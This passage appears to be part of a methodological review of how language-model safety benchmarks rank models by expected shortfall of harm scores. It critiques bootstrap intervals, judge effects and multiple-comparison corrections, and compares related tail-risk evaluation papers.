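Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change order when ranked by ES instead of the mean. Claude has a slightly lower mean but a higher ES. Each model's interval for ES contains the other's estimate, and the paper gives no interval for the difference, so this swap could be chance.

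### What the intervals cover

Each ES is an average over only about 45 prompts. To build the intervals, Abhishek and colleagues redraw the 901 prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recompute ES for every model on the same redrawn prompts. They keep each prompt's single answer and the same three judges in every redraw.

The paper limits its claims to a fixed set of prompts, so a repeat of the study would use the same prompts, and only the answers and judgments would vary. The bootstrap also includes variation between prompts, so its intervals are probably wider than the randomness of the answers requires.

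If the target is a wider population of sensitive prompts, the bootstrap accounts for randomness in the answers, because each prompt is resampled together with its answer. But the prompts would then have to be independent draws from that population. The researchers curated the set, and some of its prompts come from BBQ, a bias benchmark built from templates, so design effects could make the intervals too narrow.

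Differences between models account for 13.9% of the variance in log-risk, and differences between prompts account for 25.8%. The remaining 60.3% includes random variation in answers, judge error and real differences in how models respond to particular prompts. An analyst can't separate these with only one answer per prompt. A second answer from every model would at least show how much of the variance comes from resampling the answer and judging it again.

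Neither reading covers the choice of judges, which Abhishek and colleagues test separately by removing one judge at a time. Removing GPT-5.1 leaves the ranking unchanged, while removing either of the others changes the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. This suggests that no single judge has much effect on the ranking, but the test can't reveal a bias that all three share. Two of the judges also score their own answers, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the lowest ES. Abhishek and colleagues leave a test with entirely separate judges to future work.

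*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) uses a stronger design for this question. It pairs each of five safety benchmarks' prompt sets with each benchmark's scoring method, giving 25 combinations, to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scorer. It converts the scores to yes or no, but the same design with graded scores would show how much a model's ES depends on the scorer.

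Abhishek and colleagues call two models separable if the 95% interval for the difference in their ES excludes zero, and 44 of the 55 pairs meet this test. They correct another set of tests for multiple comparisons but report no correction for this one. If all the models had the same ES, about three of 55 accurate intervals would exclude zero by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by 55, would make intervals based on a normal distribution about 70% wider, so some of the 44 pairs might no longer count as separable. The correction would also need more than 10,000 resamples, because with 10,000 only four or five would lie beyond each end of an interval.

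Among the 11 inseparable pairs, the interval for the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 runs from −0.89 to 0.65, so one could be substantially worse than the other. This weakens the paper's suggestion that users may treat models in the same risk tier as interchangeable. Zhou's equivalence checks avoid this problem because a pair passes only if the whole interval lies inside a preset tolerance.

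The paper defines ES as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. This formula fails when scores are tied, but it is harmless here. The paper reports that 5.11% of scores fall in the tail, which is 46 prompts per model, exactly the number the formula gives when no scores tie at the quantile. Using 46 prompts instead of 45.05 lowers each ES by only about 2% of the gap between it and the quantile.

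The design also has strengths. Every model gets the same prompts, so an unusually provocative prompt affects both sides of a comparison, and the researchers compute intervals for differences instead of checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Changing the tail fraction to 10% or 2.5% reverses the order of only one pair. The researchers also state that the results don't estimate real-world harm, and that a low score may only mean that a model refused to answer.

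The extremes of the ranking seem reliable for these prompts and judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an upper limit of 2.00, far below every other model's lower limit, and it also has the lowest ES on the H scale. The two Llama models have the highest ES on both scales. The order of the models in between is much less certain.

### An earlier case for ranking by the tail

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that rankings should reflect a model's failures. They compare models by second-order stochastic dominance. For severity scores, one model dominates another if its ES is no higher than the other's at any alpha.

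Because such curves often cross, the method measures how far each pair departs from dominance. It squares the gap between the two curves at every alpha and calculates what share of the total counts against each model. The curves plot alpha times ES instead of ES itself, so after squaring, a one-point gap in the 5% ES counts only 0.05², or 1/400, as much as a one-point gap in the mean. The resulting ranking reflects the whole distribution but gives very little weight to rare, severe outputs.

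The paper's main example compares 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of answer quality. Flan-T5 ranks sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats others, and last by second-order dominance. The gap is good evidence that win rates can miss bad failures, since they ignore how badly a model loses. It is weaker evidence for tail averages in particular, because a comparison of quantiles already puts Flan-T5 eleventh.

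A second experiment measures toxicity in about 200,000 completions from each of five models. On the full set of prompts, the models rank the same by quantiles as by tail averages. The ranking depends more on which text the classifier scores. Falcon 40B ranks fourth when the classifier scores only the completion and second when it scores the prompt as well.

Nitsure and colleagues avoid mixing incompatible units by replacing each metric's values with their ranks among the outputs of all the models, then combining the ranks. But ranks don't measure how much worse one output is than the next, so a catastrophic answer and a bad one can get almost the same score if few outputs fall between them. Adding another model to the comparison also changes every model's scores.

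Their tests correct for the number of pairs, but the bootstrap has weaker support. Their proof that it is consistent assumes independent samples and covers a version of the statistic based on distribution functions. They leave the quantile version to future work. The toxicity data contain ten completions per prompt, and completions of the same prompt are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the standard error of a mean would be 1.9 times the value calculated by assuming independence.

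The printed algorithm also divides the bootstrap standard deviation by √n, although that standard deviation is already a standard error. With 5,000 samples, this would make the margin of error about 70 times too small. The mistake may be only in the printed version.

### What other recent evaluations report

Several recent evaluations examine severe outputs without estimating ES. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combines the severity of a disclosure, signs of mitigation and agreement between judges into one score. In its tests, longer adaptive attacks succeeded more often and led to more severe disclosures. A success rate alone would miss the increase in severity. But because the score mixes severity with agreement, it is hard to tell a moderate harm that every judge recognises from a grave one that they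 dispute.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares ways of making AI agents safer by scoring the risk of each step an agent takes and plotting the quantiles of those scores. Its method has lower tail risk than the baselines with all four language models tested. If one quantile curve is below another throughout the tail, no order-preserving relabelling of the scores can reverse their ES ranking, so this comparison depends less on the scoring scale than a single ES does. However, steps in the same workflow are related, so the number of steps overstates the independent evidence.

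*BioDisclose* (2026) handles dependence more carefully. It tests models on 24 biomedical scenarios, each with 20 prompts, and its bootstrap resamples whole scenarios. It also corrects its model comparisons for multiple testing. Claude's answers reach level 2 or above on the benchmark's scale 12.3 percentage points less often than GPT's, with an interval from 2.9 to 21.0 points. An ES estimate from the same data would be much less reliable, because the worst 5% of a model's 480 answers is only 24 answers, which could all come from two scenarios.

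The scale problem is easiest to avoid when severity has a natural unit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* studies prompts that make models generate extremely long answers, and measures severity by the number of tokens. An extra 1,000 tokens is the same quantity anywhere on the scale, and counting them requires no judge. The paper estimates the probability that an answer exceeds a given length. A full curve of these probabilities would also give ES, because the average excess over a threshold equals the area under the curve beyond it. But this would measure wasted computing, and most harms that red teams look for have no comparable unit.
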